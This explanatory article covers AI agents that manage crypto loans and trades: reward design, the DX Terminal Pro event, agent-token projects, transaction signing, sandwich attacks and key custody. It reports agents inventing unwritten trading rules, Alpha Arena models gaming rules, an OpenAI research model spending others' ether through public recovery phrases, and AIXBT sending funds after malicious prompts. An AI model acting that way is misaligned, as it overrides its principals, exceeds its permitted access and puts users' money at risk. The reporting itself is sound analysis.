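Fixed rules specify actions but not their purpose. A contract for the loan might repay $5,000 whenever the health factor falls below 1.05, which first happens at an ETH price of $2,362.50. Anyone can work out in advance what it will do at any price. But four repayments use up the spare $20,000, and after that the contract does nothing, even if ETH keeps falling towards the new liquidation price of $2,000.

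Lending services use rules of this kind to set their own interest rates. Qu, Gogol and colleagues (2025), in *From Rules to Rewards*, describe a common formula, in which U is the share of deposits that borrowers have taken out and U* is a target:

rate = base + U × slope₁, if U ≤ U*

rate = base + U* × slope₁ + (U − U*) × slope₂, if U > U*

With a base of zero, a target of 80% and slopes of 0.05 and 3, borrowers pay 4% at the target and 34% once U reaches 90%. The sharp increase encourages them to repay, which leaves money for depositors who want to withdraw. If too little money comes back, the contract has no other response. People can change the formula's settings, often by a vote, but Qu and colleagues found that such votes were too slow in past crises.

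A text mandate can state its purpose, so a model can apply it to unforeseen events, such as a news report that someone has hacked the lending service. But the text may not specify what to do when two of the user's wishes conflict. For example, repaying the whole loan would remove the risk of liquidation but end a loan that the user wanted to keep. Allen and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an AI to write a program that makes money from a certain contract. This request does not define a reward, so the agent has to decide what to aim for and which limits to respect.

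A reward function assigns a number to every outcome, so the designer has to decide how much the user would pay in fees to avoid a liquidation. The other two forms do not require this decision.

### A reward function for the loan

In reinforcement learning, training looks for the policy π with the highest expected discounted reward:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward in the first period, r₁ the reward in the next, and so on. E is the average over everything that might happen, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the loan, the reward in period t could be:

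rₜ = ΔVₜ − cₜ − λℓₜ

ΔVₜ is the return before costs, meaning the change in the value of the user's ETH and stablecoin minus the debt. The term cₜ is the fees and interest paid, and ℓₜ is the amount lost to liquidators. With λ = 1, a dollar lost in a liquidation counts the same as a dollar of fees. A user who especially dislikes liquidations might choose λ = 3.

The return term can reward the agent for price changes it didn't cause. If ETH rises by $50, the user's 100 ETH gain $5,000 whatever the agent does, so a policy trained in a rising market may learn that owning more ETH is always good. The designer can reduce this problem by subtracting from the return what the user would have earned if the agent had done nothing.

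A small change in the discount factor, γ, can greatly change how much future losses count. Suppose the agent acts once an hour and a decision today causes a $10,000 liquidation in 30 days, or 720 periods. The loss counts as about $4,900 today if γ is 0.999, but only about $7 if γ is 0.99, in which case it will have almost no effect on training.

### Leaving out rare losses

Suppose a designer compares two policies for the loan. The cautious one lends out the spare $20,000 where it can withdraw the money at any time. The risky one locks that money up for a higher return, borrows another $20,000 and does the same with it. Liquidators repay the whole debt and take ETH worth 5% more than they repaid. The figures are invented:

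| | Cautious policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly income after fees | $20 | $60 |
| Chance of liquidation in a week | 0.1% | 1% |
| Loss in a liquidation | $9,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected weekly result | 20 − 0.001 × 9,000 = $11 | 60 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −$40 |

If the designer leaves out the liquidation term, the risky policy scores $60 a week and the cautious one $20. Training would then produce the risky policy, which loses $40 a week on average once liquidations are counted.

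Including the term is not enough if the training data contain no liquidation. The risky policy has a 0.99⁵² ≈ 59% chance of getting through a year without one. In such a year it earns $3,120, while the cautious policy earns at most $1,040. The designer would need 299 weeks of data, almost six years, for a 95% chance of seeing the risky policy liquidated at least once.

Designers can fill the gap with simulated crashes, but the result then depends on how often they assume crashes happen. In this example, the risky policy looks better if the designer assumes its weekly chance of liquidation is below 0.49%. The true chance is only about twice that, and nobody can estimate it precisely from a few years of prices.

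### Learned policies for rates, liquidity and bids

Qu and colleagues trained policies to set interest rates for Aave's Bitcoin and ETH pools, using daily records from March 2021 to February 2025. With B for the rate borrowers pay and S for the rate depositors earn, their reward is:

R = −a(U − U*)² − bB + bkS − c[(ΔB)² + (ΔS)²]

The weights a, b, k and c are positive numbers that the designer chooses. The formula penalises distance from the target share of loans, high borrowing costs and sudden rate changes, and it rewards high returns for depositors. It has no term for bad debt (loans that borrowers never repay), although the researchers name this as one of the main problems in this kind of lending. The policy receives measures of volatility and debt as inputs, but the formula does not directly reward it for using them to prevent bad debt.

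The choice of k can also reverse the policy's incentives. On Aave, depositors earn the borrowing rate B times U, minus a share that Aave keeps as a reserve. If that share is 10% and U is 80%, the deposit rate S is 0.72B, and the two middle terms sum to bB(0.72k − 1). Higher rates increase this sum only if k is greater than about 1.39. With a smaller k, these terms reward lower borrowing rates, however risky the market is.

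The researchers preferred a method that combines the reward with a penalty for departing from Aave's past rates. They report that it adjusted rates earlier and more smoothly than Aave's rule, including in periods of stress. But the records only cover how borrowers responded to the rates Aave charged, so they cannot show whether borrowers would have repaid, or left for another service, under the learned policy's rates.

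Market making on a blockchain often means supplying the two tokens in a liquidity pool and earning a share of the trading fees. Suppose someone deposits 10 ETH and 20,000 USDC in a pool when ETH costs $2,000. If the price rises to $3,125, the deposit becomes 8 ETH and 25,000 USDC, worth $50,000. The original tokens would have been worth $51,250. The $1,250 difference is called impermanent loss because it disappears if the price returns to $2,000.

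On Uniswap v3, a widely used exchange, liquidity providers choose a price range and earn fees only while the price is within it. A narrow range earns more per dollar but, according to *Improving DeFi Accessibility through Efficient Liquidity Provisioning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), increases impermanent loss. A policy must therefore choose when to move the range and how wide to make it. In *Adaptive Liquidity Provision in Uniswap V3 with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the reward is the hourly fees plus the change in the position's value, minus gas whenever the policy moves the range. In a second version, the provider also hedges against price changes so that the policy is not rewarded for a rising market.

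A reward that omits one of these terms can make a poor strategy look good. *Uniswap Liquidity Provision* (2023) proves that its strategy earns a positive total reward if trading volume is high enough. However, its formula omits gas fees for reinvestment, which the paper lists as a future addition, so moving the range every hour costs nothing in the calculation.

Bidding for transaction order has a simpler objective. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available to whoever can insert, reorder or leave out transactions in a block. On the Polygon network, traders can bid for the right to place a transaction directly after one that moves a price. The auction lasts about 250 milliseconds and nobody sees the other bids. If the opportunity is worth v, a bid of b has an expected profit of:

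(v − b) × P(win with b)

Suppose v is $100. A $40 bid that wins half the time earns $30 on average, while a $70 bid that wins 90% of the time earns $27. Rewarding the policy for winning auctions would teach it to bid too much.

Seoev, Gremyachikh and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidding Games*, trained such a policy in a simulator built from Polygon data. It captured 49% of the available profit when competing with existing bidders. When it replaced the market leader, it captured 81% and earned 43% more than the leader had. These results come from simulated auctions and a comparison with past ones, in which competitors could not adjust their bids in response to the policy. Three of the eleven authors are affiliated with the company MEV-X and may have a commercial interest in the method.

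Allen and colleagues observe that research on AI-designed algorithms for blockchains has concentrated on settings that researchers can model cleanly. This is true of the studies above, which show that learned policies can do well on historical or simulated data but do not show what happens when other people adapt to them. Trading firms may already use such policies with real money, but they have little reason to publish the results.

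### DX Terminal Pro: 3,505 agents with real money

There is more public evidence about text mandates in live trading. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day trading event on Base in which users funded 3,505 agents. The authors belong to DX Research Group, which ran the event, and much of their data comes from its internal logs, though the trades are public.

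Each agent managed one user's account and could trade 12 memecoins, tokens whose prices depend mostly on attention. Users set five sliders (trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification) and could write strategies in plain language, but they could not choose individual trades. They could pause the agent or withdraw ETH it had not invested.

All the agents used the same model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507. Twelve to fifteen times an hour, software built a prompt from the user's settings and strategies, prices, the portfolio and recent actions. The model had to answer with buy, sell or observe (do nothing). Checks outside the model then rejected trades that broke fixed limits.

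The agents made 7.5 million decisions and about 300,000 transactions, with a trading volume of about $20 million. Agents that ran throughout the event made more than 6,000 decisions each, but the average across all agents was about 2,140, which suggests many were inactive for much of it.

Every swap cost 2.3% in fees. An agent that bought a token and later sold it at the same price kept 0.977² = 95.5% of its money, so the token's price had to rise by 4.8% for the agent to break even. On $20 million in volume, the fees would come to about $460,000.

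### How small changes to the prompt changed behaviour

The team revised the prompt 24 times in the three weeks before launch, testing it on simulated users and 3,000 replayed market situations. The main failures came from the way the model read the prompt:

| Failure | Change to the prompt | Result in tests before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Agents justified sales with rules that nobody had written, such as "Hierarchy rule #2" | Removed law-like wording, told the model that past decisions set no precedent, and forbade invented rules | Fell from 57% to 3% of sales |
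| Agents did nothing because of the trading fee | Put the fee next to typical daily price moves of 10–50% | Fell from 32.5% to under 10% of decisions to do nothing |
| Agents treated rough numbers as fixed targets | Replaced percentages with comparisons | Higher activity settings again led to more trades |
| Agents sold a crashing token although its holders were due compensation | Explained the compensation before showing the crash | Share of money invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0% |
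| Agents traded at a fixed rhythm because of the time since their last trade | Banned fixed rhythms and removed repeated entries from memory | Became less common in samples |

The fee problem shows how much the order of a prompt can matter. When the sentence about the 2.3% fee was in the eighth paragraph, the fee came up in 3% of the model's reasoning. When the team moved the sentence to the first paragraph, that share rose to 74%. Even a clear mandate from a user could therefore lead to different behaviour depending on where the software places it in the prompt.

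The model gave numbers in the prompt more weight than the team intended. One version of the prompt suggested a minimum share of "observe" decisions for each activity setting. Agents at the highest setting, 5, then traded in 8.3% of decisions, less often than those at setting 3 (10.7%) or 4 (12.9%). When told to put "up to 33%" in a token, agents treated the limit as a target, and some kept trading to get back to 33%. The loan agent could make the same mistake with "repay up to $20,000" and spend the whole reserve at the first small fall in price.

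The event's organisers periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value and compensated its holders from a reserve, in proportion to their holdings. When a token called DOGPANTS crashed before its elimination, agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, even though holding it could have paid more. The prompt had put the falling price first. To fix this, the team added the payout rules to the prompt without telling the agents whether to hold or sell.

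Whether agents stopped using invented rules is less certain, because the team measured this by having another language model label the agents' written reasoning. The new prompt also forbade naming such rules, so some agents may have followed them without mentioning them. Models' explanations were similarly incomplete in a separate test that swapped token names while keeping the market data realistic. Models chose tokens named after animals more often, even when their explanations cited only the data.

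Nor was it necessarily a mistake to do nothing because of the fee. Suppose a token is about to rise or fall by 20%. An agent that buys it and later sells needs the rise to have a probability p for which:

0.8 + 0.4p = 1.048, which means p = 0.62

Telling the model that prices often move by 10–50% a day makes a 2.3% fee look small, but it helps the user only if the agent can predict the direction of those moves at least 62% of the time. The prompt raised the share of money invested from 42.9% to 78.0%, but that increase is not evidence that users became better off.

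The team left the prompt unchanged during the live event, and the sliders worked as intended. Agents traded in 2.8% of decisions at the lowest activity setting and 16.8% at the highest. The highest setting meant about 50 trades a day for an agent that was always active. If each trade used 2% of the user's money, fees alone would cost 50 × 2% × 2.3% = 2.3% of that money every day, so an agent can follow its mandate closely and still steadily lose money.

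### Settlement success and profit

Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of valid transactions settled, meaning the blockchain carried them out. The figure leaves out answers the software could not read and trades its checks rejected. If a model proposed 1,000 trades, the checks rejected 300, and 699 of the remaining 700 settled, the success rate would still be 99.9%.

The measure also counts bad trades as successes. A purchase that settled counts even if the token lost 90% of its value an hour later. The figure is evidence that the software built and sent transactions reliably, but it does not measure profit.

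Of the 87 owners who used the sliders and strategy settings but never the chat, 41% ended the event with a profit after fees. This was the highest share in any group of active users, so most people in each of these groups made no profit.

Users who specified exit conditions or changes to settings were profitable 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. If the 41% ceiling also applies to the users with specific instructions, fewer than 10% of those with vague requests made a profit. This fits the idea that a mandate should contain conditions a program can check. But users chose their own instructions, and those who wrote precise ones may also have known more about trading.

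The event tested one model with one prompt in one market, using 12 tokens created for it. It cannot show whether another model would misread the same sentences or whether the fixes would help elsewhere. The agents also influenced one another's prices. On the third day, for example, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. The agents could not borrow, so they never faced liquidation. An agent that manages a loan can lose a large sum in an hour, and the event offers no evidence on how well a text mandate would prevent that.

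### Treasuries, token holders and autonomy

Many projects raise money by selling a token linked to an agent that supposedly invests on its own. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined whether such agents trade independently and what their backers earned. Two of the three authors work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and the other works at Ava Labs, a blockchain company. Both employers have an interest in the industry, which makes the paper's unflattering findings more credible.

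Researchers found that 1,035 of more than 1,900 projects labelled as AI offered trading or investment services. They selected ten prominent and varied examples for closer study. Only three actively traded with pooled funds. Two used passive strategies such as earning interest, and five gave advice or simulated trades. The ten are not a random sample, so these proportions may not hold for the other projects.

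The researchers could not confirm that a program had made the trades, even for the agents with public account addresses. The blockchain records that an account signed a transaction, but not whether an agent or a person decided to send it. In interviews, the team behind ElizaOS, an agent framework, said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. The team behind Virtuals, a platform with more than 17,000 agents, said that few of them were capable of advanced execution.

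The researchers analysed returns for 11 projects on Solana. By late February 2026, the projects' treasuries, meaning the funds they invested, had gained $34.3 million. The 925,323 accounts that had held the projects' tokens had lost a combined $191.7 million. These results can differ so widely because holders owned a token whose price depended on what other people would pay for it, rather than a share of the treasury. Axelrod, an agent on Virtuals, had a token worth $22.7 million at its peak, while its treasury never held more than $2,244.

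The total loss doesn't represent most of these projects, because about $166 million of it came from one, Aiccelerate DAO, where 9,982 accounts lost an average of $16,614. A single account there lost $56.7 million. The other projects' combined loss was about $26 million. Most holders had little at stake, and the median account lost no more than $30 at any of the 11 projects.

The result also depends on the method Yu and colleagues used, which inferred trades from daily balances and treated every increase as a purchase at that day's price. If someone received $1,000 worth of tokens for free and the tokens then lost 93% of their value, the average decline for these tokens, the method would record a loss of $930, even though the recipient would still be $70 ahead. The reported loss is therefore partly a fall in the value of tokens that people never paid for.

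The top 1% of the 259,016 profitable accounts received 81.4% of all gains, or $1.81 billion. About 62% of all accounts lost money. This pattern resembles that of other speculative tokens, where early buyers profit if enough people buy later, and it would look much the same if the agents had never traded.

These figures therefore do not measure how well the agents invest. A project's treasury can also gain simply because it holds tokens that went up. At Truth Terminal, the treasury lost money while token holders as a group gained $24.1 million. A fair test of an agent would compare its own trades with a simple alternative, such as holding SOL or ETH. Yu and colleagues cite a test on US stocks in which most language-model agents failed to beat buying and holding over four months. That test used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

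### Four agents that mostly kept their rules

*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely agents followed their instructions separately from whether they made money. All four authors work for Hygentra, which sells trading agents and paid for the study. The company published the trade records, so outsiders can repeat the calculations, but they cannot easily check how the company produced the records.

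The study covers 2,627 trades by four agents between February and August 2026, mostly in contracts whose value follows the price of a cryptocurrency. Only 483 of them, or 18%, were real orders. Each trade had a stop, a price at which the software closes the position to limit the loss. The table shows how much of each agent's losses stayed within its stops, and the share of winning trades that it needed to break even:

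| Agent and strategy | Trades | Losses within stops | Winning trades | Needed to break even | Average return per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1, momentum | 1,507 | 95.7% | 42.5% | 44.6% | −0.043% |
| Agent-2, reversal | 178 | 99.6% | 55.1% | 46.1% | +0.836% |
| Agent-3, breakout | 349 | 98.1% | 42.7% | 41.7% | +0.028% |
| Agent-4, trend following | 593 | 99.1% | 50.8% | 48.0% | +0.062% |

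The agents kept 97.5% of their combined losses within their stop-loss limits. But the language model only proposed each trade and its stop-loss, and ordinary software closed the position. In the simulated trades, the software did not have to find a buyer in a falling market. The result is better evidence that fixed rules outside a model work than that the model itself limits losses.

Those rules failed twice. Agent-2, the most profitable of the four, exceeded its limit of five open positions for 28 days and held as many as seven. From 13 to 25 August, a configuration change prevented the software from closing positions at their stops or profit targets. Thirty trades closed in other ways in that period, and excluding them turns Agent-3's small overall gain into a loss.

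Naja and colleagues describe Alpha Arena, a test in which the company Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade without human intervention. The models wrote their own plans for closing positions, but Nof1 found that they sometimes contradicted those plans and, in one version of the test, gamed the rules. Nof1 also warned that the trial was short and that small changes to the prompt affected the results.

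Hygentra's profits are uncertain. The average return across all trades was 0.050%, after an assumed 0.09% for fees on opening and closing a position. An extra cost of 0.05% per trade, from worse prices or the funding payments that the study leaves out, would eliminate that return. The difference between the best and worst agents was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08) once the researchers accounted for correlation between trades on the same day.

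Agent-1 shows why keeping to the rules was not enough. Its average win was 1.14% and its average loss 0.92%, so it needed to win a share of its trades equal to:

0.92 / (1.14 + 0.92) = 44.7%

Agent-1 won 42.5% of its trades. (The table's 44.6% comes from unrounded figures.) Even if every losing trade had closed no lower than its stop, Agent-1 would still have lost an average of 0.023% per trade.

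## How a decision becomes a signed transaction

Even a good decision can go wrong between the model and the blockchain. Suppose ETH trades at $2,400 and the loan agent decides to repay $20,000 of the user's $180,000 debt. The model writes a tool call:

repay(token: USDC, amount: 20000)

The software around the model has to turn this line into a transaction, sign it, send it and find out what happened.

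### Building the transaction

The software first needs the address of the lending contract and the function to call. It is safer for the developer to store the address in the tool than to let the model copy it from a web page. The software also needs the right network, because the same address may hold the lending contract on Ethereum and nothing on Base. A call to an empty address counts as successful even though no code runs. The software can check before the call that the address holds the right code, and afterwards that the debt has fallen.

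Next, the software encodes the call as bytes. The first four identify the function, and each simple input takes 32 more. A call with two inputs, the token's address and the amount, is therefore 4 + 2 × 32 = 68 bytes long. The contract reads the inputs by position, so if a function takes two amounts and the software swaps them, the contract cannot detect the error. Decoding the finished bytes and comparing them with the tool call would reveal the swap. Algithami proposes a standard format for stating what a transaction is meant to do, and the decoded bytes could be compared with that statement.

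Contracts count in whole numbers, so the software also has to convert the amount. USDC has six decimal places, and its smallest unit is a millionth of a dollar:

20,000 × 10⁶ = 20,000,000,000

ETH has 18 decimal places. If the software used 18 for USDC as well, it would try to repay 20 quadrillion dollars, and the transaction would fail because the account holds only $20,000. If the software skipped the conversion, the error would be harder to notice, because the contract would interpret 20,000 as two cents, accept the payment and leave the debt almost unchanged.

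Repaying a loan in USDC usually takes two transactions. The agent first permits the lending contract to withdraw a certain amount from its account, then calls the repayment function. Many applications ask for unlimited permission to skip the first step next time, but that permission stays in force after the loan is repaid.

### Simulating, sending and checking

Before signing, the software can have a node simulate the transaction by running it on the current state without recording the result. This uses no gas and catches most calls that would fail. If the software also compares the debt before and after the simulated transaction, it will detect that a two-cent payment leaves the debt near $180,000 instead of $160,000.

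A simulation can still mislead, because other transactions may change the state before the real one runs, and a hostile contract may behave differently when it detects a simulation. A check can also test for the wrong thing. BlockSec's *Newsletter* (2026) reports that JaredFromSubway, a bot that trades for MEV, lost about $15 million in June 2026. The bot accepted trades with fake contracts because they looked profitable, and it did not confirm that they had used up the withdrawal permissions it had granted. Listing the remaining permissions would have revealed the danger.

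The signature covers the recipient, the encoded call, the fee limits, the network and the transaction's serial number, so nobody can alter these later. It does not protect against errors made before signing. The software should sign exactly the transaction it simulated.

The software then broadcasts the transaction by sending it to a node. If the connection drops before the node replies, the node may or may not have received the transaction. A model given an error message may well call the tool again, and if the software builds a new transaction with the next serial number, the agent could pay twice. Sending the original transaction again is safe, because the network accepts each serial number from an account only once.

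The fee an agent offered may become too low while its transaction waits for inclusion. If the agent set a maximum of 30 gwei per unit of gas and the base fee rises to 50, neither that transaction nor any later one from the same account can enter a block. The agent can replace the transaction with one that has the same serial number and a higher fee. ETH may fall below $2,250 in the meantime, so an agent managing a loan needs to weigh how long it has waited against how close the loan is to liquidation.

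Once a block includes the transaction, the node can provide a receipt with a status, the gas used and a log of events. A status of 1 means the code ran to the end, and a status of 0 means the network undid its effects but kept the fee. Because the status doesn't show whether the loan is safer, the agent has to read the debt from the lending contract again, ideally through a node that has already processed the block. A debt of about $160,000 would confirm that the repayment worked.

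### Lobstar Wilde

If an agent tries to send far too much, the transfer usually fails because the account does not hold enough. The transfer can go through, however, when the account holds much more than the agent intends to spend. In February 2026, for example, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent about 52.4 million of its LOBSTAR tokens to a stranger on X who had asked for 4 SOL, or about $320.

Nik Pash (pashpashpash), the agent's developer, writes in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that he had given it an X account and a wallet holding $50,000. Strangers then created the LOBSTAR token in the agent's name and gave it 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token to give to people who begged for money.

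According to Pash, the agent's session crashed because the name in a tool call exceeded a 200-character limit. He started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. It resumed the habit but did not learn that it already held millions of tokens, which no file recorded. When the stranger asked for money, the agent bought about $300 worth of tokens and only then checked its balance. It mistook the whole balance for the tokens it had just bought and sent all of them.

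Other reports attribute the transfer to an error in units. ChainCatcher, which also reports Pash's explanation, puts the intended amount at 52,439 tokens and the amount sent at 52,439,283, a thousand times as many. The two explanations are hard to reconcile. Pash says the agent sent its entire holding of the token. MEXC's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde may have "gifted" $250,000* (2026) also describes a transfer of the entire holding, although it favours the units explanation. An error of three decimal places would have had to match the agent's balance exactly by coincidence. Pash's account does not depend on such a coincidence, and he had access to the agent's records.

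The size of the loss depends on how one values the tokens. Pash puts it at roughly $450,000, SolanaFloor at $441,000 and MEXC at about $250,000. The recipient sold the tokens for only about $40,000, because a large sale pushes down the price in a small pool. Pash had not paid for most of the tokens. He reports that the attention brought in trading fees and that the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day.

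Under either explanation, subtracting the balance before the purchase from the balance after it would have revealed the mistake, because the difference is the number of tokens the agent had just bought. Software can do this for every purchase without relying on the model's memory.

### Trades that others can see coming

A repayment has a fixed amount, but a trade's result depends on what happens just before it. Suppose another agent wants to spend 100,000 USDC in a pool of 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC. By the pool's formula, ignoring fees, it should receive:

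1,000 × 100,000 / 2,100,000 = 47.62 ETH

The agent's slippage tolerance is 5%, meaning the trade is cancelled if the price worsens by more than that. The software therefore writes a minimum of 0.95 × 47.62 = 45.24 ETH into the transaction. Anyone watching the public pool of waiting transactions can read that minimum.

A trader can profit by buying ETH immediately before the agent and selling it immediately after, a tactic known as a sandwich attack. The trader wants to push the price as high as possible without causing the agent's trade to fail. If the pool holds Y USDC after the trader's purchase, the agent will receive exactly its minimum when:

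2,000,000,000 × 100,000 / (Y × (Y + 100,000)) = 45.24

The solution is Y = 2,053,224 (using the unrounded minimum), so the trader should spend 53,224 USDC. The three trades then go as follows:

| Trade | Paid in | Received | Pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader buys | 53,224 USDC | 25.92 ETH | 974.08 ETH and 2,053,224 USDC |
| Agent buys | 100,000 USDC | 45.24 ETH | 928.84 ETH and 2,153,224 USDC |
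| Trader sells | 25.92 ETH | 58,461 USDC | 954.76 ETH and 2,094,763 USDC |

The trader earns 58,461 − 53,224 = 5,237 USDC before fees. A 0.3% pool fee on each of the trader's two trades would take about $335 of that. The trader also pays gas and usually has to bid for the position in the block. The agent gets 2.38 ETH less than it expected, worth about $4,760 at the original price of $2,000.

With a tolerance of 0.5%, the same calculation gives the trader only about $525. But a tight tolerance cancels more trades when the price moves for ordinary reasons, and an agent that needs ETH urgently may not be able to wait. The agent could instead send its transaction privately to the company that assembles the block, although it then has to trust that company not to exploit the trade.

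A simulation does not predict a sandwich attack, because the attacker's transactions don't exist yet. If the receipt later shows that the agent received almost exactly the minimum it would accept, and the same block shows one party buying just before the agent's trade and selling just after, that party probably sandwiched the trade.

### When a contract waits for a model

In the reverse arrangement, the smart contract holds the loan and requests the model's decision through an oracle. The request and the answer are separate transactions. Suppose the contract stores its request under the number 41, and the permitted answers are 0 for "wait", 1 for "repay $5,000" and 2 for "repay $20,000". The model outputs 2, and the oracle node sends this to the oracle's own contract. That contract then calls the loan contract's function for receiving answers, known as a callback, with the inputs 41 and 2.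 The callback checks the inputs and repays $20,000.

Much of the security depends on those checks. The callback has to confirm that the call comes from the oracle's contract, or anyone could supply an answer. It also has to close request 41 once it has acted, or a second delivery of the same answer could trigger a second repayment. It should reject any number other than 0, 1 or 2. If the model writes a sentence instead of a number, the node's software has to interpret it, and it is usually safest to treat an unclear answer as "wait".

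The answer may also come too late. If the model was given an ETH price of $2,400 and the price has fallen to $2,240 by the time the callback runs, a liquidator may already have taken part of the deposit. The callback can read the price feed and the debt again before it acts, and reject an answer more than a few minutes old.

A callback can also fail by running out of gas. The oracle service typically sets a gas limit in advance, and a repayment that needs more gas fails even if the model's answer is correct. The failure cannot undo the original request, which belongs to an earlier transaction. If the contract had set aside the $20,000 when it made the request, the money could stay locked unless the code lets the owner cancel after a deadline. Only someone watching from outside would notice the problem, by finding a request in the log without a matching answer.

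### Who holds the key

An agent with a wallet needs somewhere to keep its private key, and the simplest place is a file on the agent's server. If a thief copies the file, the owner can only save the money by moving it to a new account before the thief takes it. The Block's *Coldcard bitcoin exploit exposes crypto's 'original sin' of private keys* (2026) reports an estimate by Blockaid, which sells security services, that stolen keys caused nearly 75% of crypto exploit losses by value in the first half of 2026.

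An agent can leak its key without a break-in, as one called Owockibot did in February 2026. Agents that write and publish code are especially prone to such leaks, as Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* explains. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 passwords, access keys and other secrets in public settings files from Claude Code, a coding agent. Claude Code had saved them as part of commands that developers had approved for repeated use. Standard scanners, which look for typical key formats, often missed them. The count isn't specific to crypto wallets, but a wallet's key in one of those commands would have ended up in the same file.

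Keeping the key out of an agent's files does not necessarily stop the agent from spending. According to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, an OpenAI research model without a funded wallet searched for publicly known recovery phrases (the word lists from which wallets compute their keys) and spent someone else's worthless test ether.

A custodian is a company that holds the key and signs transactions at the agent's request. The agent proves its identity with a login credential, which the company can cancel if it leaks. Irish Tech News' *The risks related to AI Agent Wallets* describes a broadly similar service that Amazon's cloud division launched with Coinbase and Stripe in May 2026. The service gives agents wallets and does not require a person to approve each payment. The user has to trust the custodian to stay in business, keep its systems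 secure and sign only what the agent asks for.

Where the key is stored matters little if an attacker can give the agent orders. On 18 March 2025 AIXBT, an agent that comments on crypto markets, sent about 55 ETH, worth some $100,000, to an attacker after two malicious replies. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the agent's maintainer, known as 0rxbt, blamed unauthorised access to its dashboard and wrote that the losses were "not a result of agent manipulation". The team then paused the dashboard and moved to new keys.

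The agent's X account claimed that it "got baited" into the transfer, according to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*. This claim is weak evidence, since the account also understated the loss as 30 ETH. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) combines the two explanations, saying that someone got into the dashboard and used malicious prompts to trigger the payment. This is consistent with the maintainer's statement if he meant that nobody had tricked the agent through its public posts. He also had a reason to protect the agent's reputation, and The Block found no detailed technical analysis that would settle what happened.

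Several parties can also share a key. In a two-of-three scheme, the agent, the user's phone and a service provider each hold a share, and any two of them can produce a signature. The shares are like points on a line. If the secret is 7 and the line is f(x) = 7 + 5x, the three shares are f(1) = 12, f(2) = 17 and f(3) = 22. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the secret f(0) = 7, but a single point is compatible with any secret. Real schemes use enormous numbers, and in threshold signing the parties compute the signature together without assembling the key.

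Splitting a key protects against the theft of one share, but it does little to stop a bad decision if the provider automatically signs whatever the agent proposes. Even human signers can approve the wrong transaction. In 2025, thieves took $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit after several employees signed what their screens showed as a routine transfer.

### Accounts that are contracts

A smart-contract account lets the user decide in code which signatures the account accepts. The user might give the agent a key that can only repay the loan and expires on Friday, and keep a second key offline that can replace the first. Ethereum has two main standards for this.

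Under ERC-4337, the agent signs a message called a user operation instead of an ordinary transaction. A service called a bundler combines these messages into one transaction, which it sends from its own account to a shared contract called the EntryPoint. The EntryPoint calls each user's account contract to check the signature, runs the requested action if the signature is valid, and refunds the bundler's gas. A third party can pay for the gas, so the agent doesn't need to hold any ETH. The bundler's transaction can succeed even if the agent's action inside it fails, so the agent has to check the log for the result of its own operation.

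EIP-7702, which Ethereum adopted in its Pectra upgrade in May 2025, lets an existing account use a contract's code without moving to a new address. The owner signs an authorisation that names the contract, and the account then runs that contract's code whenever someone calls the account. The agent could, for example, grant the withdrawal permission and repay the loan in one transaction. However, anyone who has the original private key still has full control of the account, whatever limits the code sets. A user who signs an authorisation for a malicious contract can lose everything in the account. The annual review by the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) has a section on exploits involving EIP-7702.

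The arrangements differ in what a thief needs and in what the owner can do after a leak:

| Arrangement | What a thief needs | What the owner can do after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Agent holds the key | A copy of the key | Move the money to a new account |
| Custodian | The agent's credential, or access to the custodian's systems | Cancel the credential |
| Split key | Enough shares to sign | Issue new shares, if too few have leaked to sign |
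| ERC-4337 account | The agent's key, which works only within the contract's rules | Replace the agent's key in the contract |
| EIP-7702 account | The original key for full control, or the agent's key for limited control | Replace the agent's key, or move the money if the original has leaked |

### Paying for data with x402

An agent may need to buy the data it uses to make decisions. Most data services expect customers to open an account and pay by card, which is awkward for software that needs one price from a service it has never used. The x402 protocol, which Coinbase developed, builds payment into the web request. It is named after HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved decades ago.

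Suppose the loan agent wants an ETH price that costs a tenth of a cent. The documentation from Polygon describes the exchange:

1. The agent requests the price from the data service.
2. The service answers with code 402 and lists the payments it accepts. An amount of 1000 in USDC means $0.001, because of the six decimal places.
3. The agent signs a payment authorisation and repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
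4. The service passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that checks it and submits the payment to the blockchain.
5. The service returns the price with a receipt for the payment.

Fireblocks' *x402 protocol reference* splits the facilitator's work into two calls. The first verifies the signature without moving money, and the second settles the payment. In the usual method for USDC, the authorisation fixes the payer, the recipient, the amount, a validity period and a single-use random number. The facilitator therefore can't raise the amount, redirect the payment or collect it twice, but it can fail to submit the payment.

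Such small payments make sense only on networks with low fees. At an ETH price of $2,400, a plain transfer with the earlier example's fee of 0.0042 ETH would cost about $10, ten thousand times the price of the data. Frequent requests also add up, even at a tenth of a cent each. One request a minute costs $1.44 a day, or about $526 a year, which is a lot for an agent that manages $20,000 in spare cash.

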